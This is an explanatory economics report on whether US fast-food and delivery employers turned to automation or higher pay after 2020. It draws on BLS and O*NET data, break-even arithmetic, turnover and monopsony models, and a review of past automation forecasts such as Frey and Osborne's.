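# Automation or higher pay: what happened to low-paid physical jobs in fast food and delivery after 2020

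## Which jobs are at issue, and what do automation, repricing and churn mean?

Fast-food workers take orders, cook and pack simple food, and clean up. Delivery couriers carry meals or parcels to customers. Both jobs are physical and pay less than the typical American job, and most people can learn them within a month or so. Many workers leave within a year.

Forecasters long expected machines to take over fast food and delivery work early. The expectation grew after 2020, when COVID-19 made workers scarce, because employers who can't fill shifts have a reason to buy machines. But they can also pay more, charge customers more, close earlier, or get customers to do part of the work. Finding out what employers did requires separating automation from job cuts and staff turnover, because a restaurant can install ordering screens without cutting any jobs, and can lose two dozen workers a year without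 replacing any of them with machines.

### What the work consists of

A fast-food worker on a lunch shift might start by restocking cups and sauces and brewing coffee. When the queue forms, the worker takes an order, keys it in, takes the money, tells the kitchen about any special request, such as a burger without onions, fills the drinks, wraps and bags the food and hands it over, perhaps two hundred times. After the rush, the worker clears tables and mops the floor.

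*Fast Food and Counter Workers*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database of occupations, scores tasks for importance out of 100. The customer-facing tasks score slightly higher than the physical ones. Taking payment gets 85, recording orders 84, and dealing with customers' comments and complaints 83. Cleaning gets 79, cooking and preparing simple food 77, and wrapping it 75. The job also involves coordination, such as watching stock, warning the kitchen of shortages and passing on special orders. Some tasks combine more than one kind of work. Taking an order is partly conversation and partly data entry, and a machine that does the data entry well may be no use with a customer who wants to complain.

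In the survey behind the O*NET entry, 89 percent of respondents reported constant contact with other people, 78 percent dealt with unpleasant or angry people every day, and 64 percent made repetitive motions almost continually. Forty-seven percent already called the job moderately automated. The category also includes cafeteria servers and hospital dietary aides, so these percentages cover more than fast food workers.

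The work is physical mostly because workers stand nearly all day. Across all food preparation and serving jobs, workers spent 97.2 percent of the day standing in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Food preparation and serving related occupations*. Only 1.4 percent could choose whether to sit or stand, and 78.8 percent had schedules that varied. Crew members also lift stock and equipment weighing up to 50 pounds, according to the bureau's *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers*.

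A courier who delivers restaurant meals for an app spends more of the day alone than a fast-food worker does. The best description of the job is in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC* (2022), which uses records the city subpoenaed from the apps. The courier logs in, waits for an offer and accepts or declines it. After accepting, the courier rides to the restaurant, waits if the food isn't ready, and takes it to the customer. The average delivery in late 2021 covered 1.77 miles. Couriers spent 61 percent of their working time on trips and 39 percent on call. While on call, they received an offer every 4 minutes and accepted one every 11.

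A courier's physical tasks are riding and carrying, and contact with the customer lasts a few seconds at the door. The rest of the job is coordination, much of which software already does. The app matches couriers to orders and sets the price of each trip, but the courier still decides which offers to take and which app to work for. Of the New York couriers, 56.3 percent worked for more than one app.

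Parcel drivers do heavier delivery work. They load a van at a distribution center, make many stops on a set schedule, unload at each one, do the paperwork and report any trouble on the road. Most work full time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers*, while the New York app couriers averaged 20.7 hours a week.

### How many people, at what pay

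The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the latest national figures, for May 2025. Its pay figures include tips but not overtime.

| Occupation | Employees | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,854,050 | $15.00 |
| Fast-food cooks | 641,070 | $14.85 |
| Light truck drivers (mostly parcel and van delivery) | 983,300 | $21.57 |
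| Driver/sales workers (sales routes, but also takeout delivery) | 409,180 | $18.64 |
| Couriers and messengers | 68,640 | $18.85 |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $24.51 |

These jobs have close to six million employees, three quarters of them in food. Fast food and counter work is about tied with retail sales as the country's second-largest occupation. Its pay range is narrow, with the lowest-paid tenth of workers earning $10.98 an hour or less and the highest-paid tenth earning $20.51 or more, according to O*NET's *National Wages*.

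Annual pay figures for these jobs are misleading because they assume full-time work. The official $31,200 a year for a fast-food worker is the hourly wage of $15.00 multiplied by 2,080 hours. In early 2025, food-service employees averaged about 25 hours a week, or closer to 24 excluding supervisors, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll data. At 24 hours a week, $15.00 an hour comes to about $18,700 a year.

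Delivery pays more per hour than fast food and is more dangerous. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers in the couriers and messengers industry, which consists largely of parcel carriers, reported 77,000 injuries and illnesses in 2023. That was 9.2 for every 100 full-time workers, about twice the rate for transportation and warehousing as a whole. An undated bureau chart, *Number and rate of nonfatal work injuries by industry subsector*, shows a slightly lower rate of 8.9. Across private industry, employers reported 2.4 million cases in 2025, down 3.0 percent from 2024, according to the bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). Restaurant injuries tend to be slips, cuts and burns, and 29 percent of O*NET's respondents reported facing minor burns, cuts, bites or stings every day.

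Most app couriers are independent contractors, so they have no employer to report their injuries. They also pay their own costs, so their hourly earnings are not comparable with a wage. In New York in late 2021, they made $14.18 an hour including tips and spent $3.06 of that on vehicles, phones and traffic tickets.

### Automating a task, removing a job, raising its price

Automation here means that a machine or software does a task that a paid worker used to do. The term applies to individual tasks, and whether a job also disappears depends on what the employer does with the time saved.

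Suppose a restaurant averages 20 staff, each working 25 hours a week, for a total of 500 hours. It installs ordering screens that save 50 of those hours, the equivalent of two jobs. Customers now enter their own orders, and the screens only record them and take payment. The owner could dismiss two people, leave the next two vacancies empty, cut everybody's week by two and a half hours, or use the saved hours for bagging delivery orders. The screens have automated order-taking in every case, but the number of jobs falls only in the first two, and only in the first is anyone fired. You therefore can't work out how many jobs were lost by counting machines. The job count also leaves out the harm to workers whose hours are cut.

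Repricing is a lasting rise in what employers pay for a job relative to other jobs, whether the market or a law causes it. The median fast-food and counter worker earns 61 percent of the median for all occupations. If both medians rise by 10 percent, fast-food workers earn more dollars, but their job hasn't been repriced because the ratio is still 61 percent. A signing bonus that disappears when hiring gets easier doesn't count either, because it doesn't last. An employer can reprice a job and automate parts of it at the same time, and the higher wage can itself be the reason for buying a machine.

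### Turnover and churn

The separation rate, also called turnover, is the number of workers who quit or are dismissed in a period, divided by average employment. Suppose the restaurant with 20 staff loses 24 workers in a year. Its separation rate is 24 ÷ 20, or 120 percent.

A turnover rate above 100 percent usually means that some positions were refilled repeatedly while other workers stayed. For example, a dozen people might stay all year while the remaining positions change hands about three times each. At a rate of 120 percent, the average stay among everyone who passes through is roughly ten months.

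Churn is the hiring and leaving beyond what is needed to change the number of jobs. The restaurant grew by 26 − 24 = 2 jobs, and two hires would have been enough for that. All the other moves were replacement:

churn = hires + separations − change in jobs (ignoring its sign) = 26 + 24 − 2 = 48 moves

Those 48 moves are 24 departures and 24 replacement hires. The owner had to recruit and train 26 people to end the year with two more workers than at the start.

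The same pattern holds nationally. Food and beverage serving and related jobs number 5.0 million, three quarters of them in fast food and counter work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 1,160,000 openings a year in this group over the decade to 2034, but growth of only about 27,000 jobs a year. Nearly all the openings therefore come from workers leaving. Even this understates churn, because the Bureau's replacement figure covers only people who change occupation or stop working, and so leaves out a cook who moves from one burger chain to another.

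The restaurant's 48 moves could reflect workers leaving for better jobs, or workers losing their jobs because their tasks have disappeared. A cashier might quit for a warehouse job that pays $3 an hour more. That kind of churn is often good for the worker, and it pushes the restaurant to raise pay. But the owner might instead install screens, dismiss two order-takers and hire two people to pack delivery orders. Total employment would stay the same and churn would rise by four moves, just as it would if two people had quit and the owner had replaced them.

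Separating quits from layoffs helps only partly. A worker who loses hours after the screens arrive may leave, and the employer will record a quit. If the owner dismisses the two order-takers and hires nobody, employment falls by two, and those departures don't count as churn under the definition above, even though they are a clear case of displacement.

### What the official statistics measure

Three Bureau surveys of employers supply most of the American evidence. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey records how many workers were hired, quit, or were laid off or dismissed each month. It reports monthly rates, so the example restaurant's 120 percent a year would appear as about 10 percent a month, and it combines restaurants with hotels. The monthly payroll survey, known as Current Employment Statistics, covers jobs, hours and average hourly earnings by industry. The occupational survey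 used for the table above reports pay for particular jobs, such as fast-food cook. Its May 2025 estimates combine answers the Bureau collected from November 2022 onward, with older wages adjusted to May 2025, so it measures levels better than sudden changes.

All three start from employers' payrolls, so they leave out app couriers who work as contractors. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection estimated that about 61,000 people delivered for restaurant apps in the city in any given week in the spring of 2022. That is close to the 68,640 couriers and messengers in the occupational survey for the entire country. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that include the self-employed imply only about 30,000 self-employed driver/sales workers nationwide in 2024, though some app couriers are probably counted in other categories.

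Household surveys ought to do better, since they reach people whether or not they have an employer. The main one, the Current Population Survey, samples about 60,000 households a month, but it can easily miss someone who delivers only on the occasional weekend. It asks about a single week, and its 2023 supplement on temporary and alternative work collected nothing beyond a person's second job. Kaplan, Walker and Narine (2026), in *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement*, tested questions covering four weeks. Of the 247 people in their online test who had done app work in the past four weeks, 34 had done none in the past week. The volunteers came from a paid survey panel, so this share, about one in seven, is only a hint of what a one-week question misses nationally.

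The wording of the questions has also caused errors. When the Bureau first asked about app work, in 2017, so many people wrongly answered yes that its staff had to recode the replies by hand. The corrected figure was 1.0 percent of total employment. Estimates also depend heavily on the time window. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* reports a later national survey in which 1.6 percent of adults had done platform work of any kind as their primary job in the past week, and 4.4 percent had done some in the past six months.

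The apps' own records, by contrast, overstate the number of couriers. The four largest apps in New York had 219,787 accounts with at least one delivery in the last quarter of 2021. The city's department estimated that these belonged to about 122,000 people, twice the number at work in a typical week. The records also don't provide an ordinary separation rate, because a courier who stops opening the app hasn't resigned and may be back next month. Of the couriers' phone numbers, 39 percent were linked to deliveries in two or fewer weeks of that quarter.

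## When does a hard-to-fill job get a machine, and when does it get a higher wage?

An owner who can't keep a job filled can buy a machine or offer a raise. The raise goes to everybody on the payroll, including people who would have stayed without it. The machine costs the same whether it removes ten hours of work a day or none. You can estimate how much money each brings back with fairly simple arithmetic.

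### What a machine has to save

A machine pays for itself when:

yearly cost of the machine < paid hours removed × hourly labour cost + replacement costs avoided

Suppose a machine costs $36,000 a year, including maintenance. Payroll taxes and insurance add 10 percent to wages, so a worker on $15 an hour costs $16.50. Suppose the machine also saves $2,400 a year in recruiting and training, which is the cost for one position with 120 percent annual turnover at $2,000 per departure. To break even, the machine must save another $33,600 by replacing hours of work. At $16.50 an hour, that is 2,036 hours a year, or about 5.6 hours a day with no days off. At a wage of $20 an hour, it would need to replace only about 4.2 hours a day.

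You can also fix the hours and solve for the break-even wage, the hourly wage above which the machine costs less than the labour it replaces. If this machine saves six hours of labour a day, the break-even wage is about $14. At five hours it is just under $17, and at four hours just under $21. Misjudging the hours saved by one therefore matters as much as a change of roughly $3 to $4 in hourly pay.

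Real prices can be higher. The chief executive of Miso Robotics said its robotic fry station, Flippy, costs restaurants about $5,000 a month, "less than you would pay the equivalent human" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet your new robot fry cooks*). At $60,000 a year, and with the same allowances as before, Flippy would have to save 9.6 hours of labor a day to break even at a wage of $15 an hour, or 7.2 hours at $20. The claim could well be true of a fry station that is staffed from morning until late evening, but it can't be true of one that needs a full-time worker only at lunch and dinner.

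The formula counts the hours cut from the payroll, which may be far fewer than the hours the machine works. If a robot does the frying but the cook stays on shift, the owner pays for both. At three in the afternoon, a restaurant might have two people working, one in the kitchen and one at the counter. It could take every order that hour through an ordering screen and still need both workers.

Rogelberg repeats an example from a 2024 study by researchers at MIT and IBM. A bakery employs five people at $48,000 a year each, and an AI system takes over a visual inspection task that uses 6 percent of their time. The potential saving is about $14,000 a year, already too little to cover the system. But 6 percent of an eight-hour day is only about 29 minutes per person, so the bakery saves the $14,000 only if it can shorten everyone's day by half an hour or combine the five half-hours into useful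 work.

A machine can also make money by increasing sales. If customers leave the lunch queue because the fryer can't keep up, a faster fryer brings in more sales even with the same number of staff. It doesn't increase sales if the delay is at the drive-through window.

### What a raise brings back

The example restaurant pays 20 people $15 an hour for 25 hours a week, or $390,000 a year. A 7 percent raise costs $27,300 a year before payroll charges. Suppose each 1 percent of extra pay reduces the separation rate by 2 percent (a separation elasticity of −2). The raise then cuts departures by 14 percent, from 24 a year to between 20 and 21. At $2,000 per replacement, the owner saves about $6,700 a year, or about a quarter of the cost of the raise.

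Savings from lower turnover alone would cover the whole cost only if the elasticity were about −8 or each departure cost about $8,100.

A separation elasticity of −2 is plausible for employers in general. *Monopsony in Movers* (Bassier, Dube and Naidu, 2022) studied how departures vary with firms' pay policies, and its results imply that a firm's workforce grows by about 4 percent for each 1 percent it adds to pay. Economists usually attribute about half of that growth to workers staying longer and half to easier hiring, which gives a separation elasticity near −2. But the paper found weaker responses among low-wage workers and in high-turnover sectors, so −2 may overstate the response at a burger restaurant. California's $20 fast-food wage later gave economists a chance to measure the response in the industry itself.

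The $2,000 figure is easier to check. *Employee Replacement Costs* (Dube, Freeman and Reich, 2010) used 2003 and 2008 surveys of California employers about the cost of replacing a worker, including the time a new person takes to learn the job. The cost averaged about $2,000 for manual workers and $4,000 for all workers, and the average as a share of annual pay was 9 percent. Inflation since then would raise the manual figure to $3,000 or more, though it covers trades that take longer to learn than fast food.

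Restaurant figures are similar. Black Box Intelligence's *State of Restaurant Workforce* (2025) puts the cost of replacing an hourly worker at $2,706, up from about $2,300 a year earlier. Training makes up roughly 35 percent of that cost. The company's undated page *Workforce Intelligence for Restaurants* gives $1,956 for an hourly crew member. Black Box sells turnover data to restaurant chains, so it has some interest in making turnover look expensive.

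Employers' own estimates may also miss costs that are never invoiced. *How Costly is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) measured these costs from daily sales at 118 menswear stores of one Chinese company. Sales staff had to give two weeks' notice, so the study could measure changes in sales before a departure as well as after it. Nearly two thirds of the lost output came before the worker left, partly because colleagues were busy recruiting and partly because effort slackened. In total, a departure cost the company about 63 days of that worker's wages.

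Broader collections of case studies show higher costs for replacing a worker. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs* pools 31 cases, including jobs in finance and healthcare, with an average cost of 39.6 percent of annual pay and a median of 23.5 percent. In a 2012 review by the Center for American Progress, replacing workers who earned $75,000 or less cost about 10 to 30 percent of their pay, while replacing some executives cost more than twice their annual salary.

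Here is what each estimate would mean for the example restaurant, where a worker earns $19,500 a year:

| Source of estimate | Cost per departure | Share of the 7 percent raise recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Dube and colleagues, 9 percent of pay | $1,755 | 22 percent |
| Black Box Intelligence, crew member | $1,956 | 24 percent |
| Black Box Intelligence, hourly worker, 2025 | $2,706 | 33 percent |
| Kuhn and Yu, 63 days' wages | $3,366 | 41 percent |
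| Washington Center for Equitable Growth, median | $4,583 | 56 percent |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth, average | $7,722 | 95 percent |

The $2,000 figure is reasonable for fast food, and perhaps a little low. The raise wouldn't fully pay for itself under any of the estimates, and the closest one is an average that a few expensive cases pull well above the median. Kuhn and Yu found that a raise was even further from paying for itself at the menswear company they studied. Savings from lower turnover would have covered it only if the quit elasticity were above 16.8 in absolute value, far beyond any estimate they knew of. Staff there stayed 2.3 years on average, so turnover was a smaller expense relative to wages than in a restaurant that loses 24 people a year.

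### Why an employer may settle for high turnover

Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay less than the competitive wage without losing all its workers. In a textbook competitive market, a restaurant that paid slightly less than the going wage would lose all its staff, and one that paid the going wage could hire as many people as it wanted. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) measures monopsony power by the elasticity of labour supply to a single firm. If the elasticity is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 percent loses 20 percent of its workforce. Most estimates fall between 1 and 4, with a median around 2.

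An employer can have this power even if there are thirty restaurants on the same road, because workers know about only some of the vacancies and also care about the commute, the shifts and the people they work with. If the elasticity is 2 and nothing else constrains the employer, the most profitable wage is two thirds of what an extra hour of work brings in, so an hour worth $22.50 to the restaurant would earn the worker $15. Caldwell and colleagues caution against using this rule to infer actual wages, because minimum wages, fairness norms and the need to motivate staff also affect pay.

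The same elasticity can explain why a job stays hard to fill. If the example restaurant wants a 21st worker, it needs 5 percent more staff, so the owner must raise everyone's pay by 2.5 percent, to about $15.38. The new worker costs about $20,000 a year, and the raise for the other 20 adds $9,750. Spread over the new worker's 1,300 hours, the total is nearly $23 an hour. An owner who expects the extra worker to bring in only $20 an hour will leave the vacancy open at $15 and report a labour shortage.

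A restaurant that is short of staff should compare the cost of a machine with the $23, not the $15, because a machine lets the owner avoid raising everybody's pay. A legal minimum wage can weaken the case for a machine. If the law already requires $16 for everybody, and enough people will work at that wage, one more worker costs $16 an hour.

The wage-posting model, which Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, take from earlier work by Burdett and Mortensen, adds turnover to this picture. Employers announce a wage, workers receive occasional offers from elsewhere, and they move when an offer pays more. Slightly condensed, the separation rate at a wage *w* is:

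S(w) = d + λ × (1 − F(w))

Here *d* is the share of workers who leave for reasons unrelated to pay, *λ* is the rate at which offers arrive, and *F(w)* is the share of offers that pay no more than *w*. Suppose *d* is 3 percent a month and *λ* is 10 percent. A restaurant whose pay matches or beats 30 percent of offers loses 3 + 7 = 10 percent of its staff a month, or 120 percent a year. One whose pay matches or beats 80 percent of offers loses 5 percent a month. A tight labour market raises turnover most at low-paying employers. If hiring picks up everywhere and offers arrive twice as often, the low payer's rate rises to 17 percent a month and the better payer's to 7.

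High turnover is partly a choice in this model. An owner can raise *w* and lose fewer people, or leave *w* alone and keep recruiting. Savings from lower turnover cover only a quarter of the cost of the example restaurant's raise, so the owner may reasonably decide to keep paying $15 and replace 24 people a year. Higher pay also attracts applicants, which matters much more to an owner with empty shifts and lost sales than to one with plenty of applicants.

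Employers who choose high turnover can also arrange the work around it. The Chinese company that Kuhn and Yu studied enforced the notice period, kept experienced temporary workers available, had existing staff help recruit and paid commissions to teams. Only a quarter of departures left a store short-staffed. Fast-food chains adapt to turnover with simple tasks, written procedures and short training.

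### Kitchens that stay the same until they close

*Industry Dynamics and the Minimum Wage* (Aaronson, French and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption, used so far, that an owner can add a machine at any time. In its "putty-clay" model, someone planning a new restaurant can choose any mix of workers and equipment (the putty), but the mix is fixed once the restaurant opens (the clay). After that, the owner can only run the restaurant as built or close it.

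They developed the model to explain why restaurant closings and openings both rose after minimum wage increases. They had used payroll records to compare limited-service restaurants, where customers pay before eating, in counties near the state borders after California, Illinois, Minnesota, Oregon and Washington, DC, raised their minimum wages between 2001 and 2006. A 10 percent rise in the minimum wage increased the share of restaurants closing in a year from 5.7 percent to about 7.1 percent, and increased openings from 8.7 percent to about 9.9 percent. Employment at restaurants that stayed open hardly changed.

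The increase in openings makes sense if new restaurants have an advantage that existing ones lack. If owners could freely rearrange an existing kitchen, higher wages should have produced more closures and fewer openings. In the model, a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage adds 1.03 percent to an existing restaurant's costs but only 0.97 percent to a new one's, because the new one can be designed to use less labour. This small difference is enough to close restaurants that were already near closing.

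Jobs therefore disappear slowly. One year after a 10 percent wage rise, employment in the model is 0.8 percent lower, mostly because higher prices have put off some customers. After about 18 years, when every old restaurant has gone, it is 4 percent lower. In a town with 2,000 restaurant jobs, that means 16 fewer jobs after one year and 80 fewer eventually. Counting jobs only a year or two after a wage rise would miss most of the automation.

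I would treat the pattern of closures as better established than the long-run prediction.

Aaronson and colleagues had no records of equipment. They inferred that new restaurants use more of it partly because openings rose mainly among chains, which spend a smaller share of their sales on pay than independents do. The rise in openings loses statistical significance under a stricter calculation of the margin of error, and both effects shrink to almost nothing when the sample includes the smallest restaurants. The 4 percent estimate also depends on an assumption, taken from earlier research, about how easily equipment can replace workers. Under the other assumptions they tried, it falls to between 1.5 and 2.4 percent.

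Restaurants can also add some equipment after opening, so the assumption that nothing can change is too strict. An ordering screen fits in front of an old counter. A fry robot is more awkward because staff in a narrow kitchen have to work around it. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that the real gains come from redesigning the whole restaurant around the robot, which is much easier before the restaurant opens.

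### What else an owner can do

Employers can cover some of the cost of higher pay without machines or lower turnover, most obviously by raising prices. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024), a survey of research on how employers adjust, describes the evidence on price increases and productivity gains as relatively clear, and the evidence on some other responses as still at an early stage.

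In the standard theory that Aaronson and colleagues describe, higher wages reduce employment in two ways. Employers replace some labour with equipment, and they raise prices, so customers buy less. The second effect can be small in fast food. The researchers assume that minimum-wage labour makes up a tenth of a restaurant's costs, so a 10 percent wage rise adds about 1 percent to prices. They estimate that customers then buy a little over half a percent fewer meals. Raising prices is easier when a law increases every competitor's wages than when only one owner gives a raise.

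Owners can also open for fewer hours. Two people working the last hour of the evening cost $33 at a $15 wage and $44 at a $20 wage, including payroll charges. If that hour brings in $40 after ingredients, staying open is worthwhile at the lower wage but not at the higher one. Closing an hour earlier reduces the hours of work the restaurant needs without the owner buying a machine.

An owner can also leave the job unfilled and let quality fall. With three people on a shift instead of four, queues get longer and tables get dirtier, while customers pay the same price. Or customers can do some of the work themselves by filling their own drinks, clearing their own trays and entering their own orders. This often needs much simpler equipment than full automation, because customers do the parts that require sight and dexterity.

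Some responses to a higher minimum wage hurt the workers who stay. *How Do Firms Respond to Minimum Wage Increases?*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, covers cuts to benefits, demands for more effort, a shift towards more skilled workers, and evasion of the law. A raise of $1 an hour is worth less to a worker who loses free meals or has to do the work of one and a half people. Zipperer, in *Turnover, Prices, and Reallocation*, emphasises responses that are better for workers: lower turnover, higher prices and movement to better-paying employers.

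Finally, the owner can accept less profit, for a time that depends on how much profit there was. In a fully competitive market, nobody opens a new restaurant that can't cover its costs, so prices eventually have to rise. An employer with monopsony power has been keeping part of the value its workers produce, so it can raise wages further without changing anything else.

An owner can easily combine these responses. If payroll at the example restaurant is 24 percent of sales, the average that Aaronson and colleagues report for 22 large limited-service chains, the restaurant sells about $1.6 million of food a year. A 1 percent price rise brings in about $16,000 if few customers leave, and lower turnover saves $6,700. That leaves about $4,300 of the $27,300 raise, which the owner could cover from profit or by closing early on quiet nights.

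### How lost jobs can weaken the case for the next machine

The break-even calculation treats the wage as fixed, which is reasonable for one restaurant but not for a whole industry. If many restaurants install machines, the displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere. More applicants for each vacancy push wages down, which reduces the saving from the next machine. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, credit this feedback to Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on automation.

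If the $36,000 machine removes 4.5 hours of work a day, it saves about $38,500 a year at a wage of $20 an hour, including $2,400 of avoided turnover, so it pays. If the wage falls to $18, it saves about $34,900 and no longer pays. Turnover would probably fall too, since workers would have fewer other offers, and that would reduce the savings further.

Automation can push wages down, which makes further automation less attractive, but this feedback has limits. A binding minimum wage stops pay from falling, so the next machine stays as attractive as the last one. Fast-food workers can also take jobs in shops and warehouses, and a few hundred extra applicants barely move wages in a large city. Restaurants will usually keep using machines they have already bought, because they can't recover most of the money. And as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out, workers gain little if automation stops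 because wages have fallen towards the cost of the machine.

### Does turnover invite machines or keep them out?

High turnover gives employers reasons to automate. The $2,400 a year spent keeping each position filled comes to about $1.85 for each hour worked. A machine avoids that expense and also covers shifts that would otherwise go unstaffed. Miso's chief executive told Rogelberg that short-order cooks are among the hardest fast-food workers to retain, because fry stations are messy and can be dangerous. High turnover also makes it easier to cut jobs without dismissing anyone, because employers can leave vacancies unfilled, and the example restaurant has two in an average month. Work that a new hire can learn in a few days may also be simple and standardised enough for a machine.

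The counterargument is that high turnover usually goes with low pay, and low pay makes machines a bad investment. The $1.85 is small next to an hourly labour cost of $16.50. Even a doubling of turnover would strengthen the case for a machine only about as much as a $1.70 raise would. Employers who are used to constant departures also have less reason to spend money preventing them.

Turnover can also make a machine less useful. Someone has to clean it, clear jams and know what to do when it stops, and the worker who learned to do this may leave within a year. Annual turnover among managers in limited-service restaurants was about 44 to 47 percent through 2024 and 2025, according to Black Box Intelligence, so the manager who oversaw the installation may not stay long enough to reorganise shifts around the machine. High turnover also lets a restaurant reduce its staff within a month by not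 hiring when sales fall, whereas it would still owe the lease on a machine.

Both arguments could be right, since turnover could lead owners to buy machines and then keep them from getting much use out of the equipment. Comparing high-turnover and low-turnover restaurants wouldn't settle the matter, because they also differ in pay, management and location. Studies of whether expensive labour leads to robots don't settle it either, because they test the effect of wages rather than turnover.

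A better test would compare restaurants in the same chain, with the same pay and access to the same equipment, where turnover differs for an unrelated reason. A new bus route might make one restaurant easier to reach, so that its staff stay longer. If high turnover leads restaurants to automate, that restaurant should buy fewer machines than the others. If high turnover discourages automation, it should buy more, keep them running longer and cut more paid hours with each one. The chain could also assign machines at random to restaurants with high and low turnover, then compare scheduled hours before and after. No fast-food study appears to have run either test.

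## What did forecasters expect, and how have their forecasts fared?

People predicted automated restaurants soon after the word "robot" entered English. In March 1931 an Ohio newspaper announced that diners would press buttons and kitchen robots would cook the food, deliver it, collect the bill and clear the dishes, according to Gizmodo's *Restaurant Robots (1931)*.

You can check a forecast of job losses against employment figures only if it gives the number of jobs and a date. Most of the well-known forecasts omit at least one of these. The most famous numbers estimate whether a machine could do the work, and don't predict job losses.

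### Robots as the only option

In 1988 Joseph Durocher, a professor of hotel administration, told the *New York Times*, "The fast food industry has no alternative. It will have to robotise." Durocher thought restaurants could no longer afford people to stand at a drinks machine or watch burgers cook, and new immigration laws had just made hiring harder. He did not say when robots would arrive. The Progressive, a left-wing magazine, repeats the quotation in an article about the industry's long history of promising automation. In *Fast Food Service*, written at about the same time, the roboticist Joseph Engelberger saw an opportunity for robots in the "bewildering turnover" that was driving managers to despair.

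Fast-food chains could instead keep hiring. The number of fast-food and counter workers grew by 35 percent between 1999 and 2009, and by almost 30 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to a 2022 article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Restaurant companies had already tried automation. In the early 1960s the American Machine & Foundry Company built AMFare, a drive-in on Long Island where customers ordered by pushing buttons and a mechanised kitchen made the food. It needed 40 hours of labour a day, against 90 at an ordinary drive-in of the same size, but those hours came from highly trained machine operators. The system still cost too much, and changing the menu was nearly impossible. In the 1980s Burger King designed machines to take orders, broil and assemble burgers, cook fries and serve drinks, but new managers shelved the project before anyone had tested it widely. *Even With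 Rising Wages, Robot Revolution Skips Restaurants* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, quotes a former executive who recalled asking whether the machines would be a "maintenance nightmare".

In 1993, David Scherb, a vice president of PepsiCo, which then owned KFC, Taco Bell and Pizza Hut, gave a congressional committee a forecast that was partly a threat. He said that if the law made the company pay for workers' health insurance, its restaurants would hire fewer people, let turnover shrink the staff, and bring in touch-screen ordering and automated card payment. Congress never passed the proposal, so nobody can know whether he was right about the jobs, but restaurants adopted touch screens and card readers anyway.

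### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated for 702 American occupations the probability that computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt sure about. A job got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

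They then took nine measures of each occupation from O*NET. Three concern physical difficulty (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions). Two concern creativity, and four concern dealing with people, such as persuasion and negotiation. A statistical model learned how these measures related to the 70 labels and gave every occupation a score, *f*, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

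P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2.4 gives about 0.92. These are the results for the jobs at issue here:

| Occupation, as named in 2013 | Label given by hand | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Driver/sales workers | none | 0.98 |
| Counter attendants | none | 0.96 |
| Couriers and messengers | 1 | 0.94 |
| Food preparation and serving workers, including fast food | none | 0.92 |
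| Fast-food cooks | 1 | 0.81 |
| Light truck or delivery drivers | 1 | 0.69 |

Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the labelled jobs, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. On average, given one job labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the model ranked the job labelled 1 higher about 89 percent of the time. But this only measures agreement with the people who labelled the jobs, so the model would reproduce any mistakes they made about what a robot could do in a kitchen.

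The model also disagreed with some of their labels in odd ways. They had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave waiters 0.94, as American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out. Maids, also labelled not automatable, scored 0.69, the same as delivery drivers, who were labelled automatable.

The model's treatment of manual work is probably the bigger problem for fast food. Frey and Osborne wrote that robots were still poor at handling irregular objects and that this problem probably wouldn't be fully solved in the next decade or two. Yet the occupations they gave a high probability of automation required more manual dexterity, on average, than those they gave a low probability (36 against 22 on the O*NET scale). The low-probability occupations stood out for creativity and social skill, which burger cooks need less of. The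 model could therefore give fast-food cooks a high probability even though they handle irregular objects all day.

Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They did not account for future wages, the price of machines, labour shortages or regulation, which make up nearly everything an owner would use to calculate whether a machine would cover its cost. The 0.92 for fast-food workers therefore doesn't mean that 92 percent of the jobs will disappear, or that there's a 92 percent chance of losing them by 2033.

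That makes the number very hard to prove wrong. If people still do a job in 2026, machines might be able to do it but employers might not find it worth automating. The label assigned by hand to fast-food cooks is easier to judge because it was about the equipment of 2013, and it looks wrong. In 2016, robotics experts told Reuters that many kitchen jobs were still too complex for robots, which couldn't multitask and weren't necessarily safe beside people in a cramped space.

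### How the estimates turned into predictions

Descriptions of the paper often dropped its caveats. In undated slides, Osborne himself described the work as predicting "automatability by 2030", a firmer date than the paper gave. *USA Today* combined the probabilities with figures from EMSI, a labour-market data company, and reported that 70 percent of low-skill positions had a high risk of automation in 10 to 20 years, according to Lightcast's *Low skill jobs are booming but they're at greatest risk for automation*. Even the 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article, which is sceptical of the whole literature, describes the 47 percent as a forecast of a decline in the total number of jobs.

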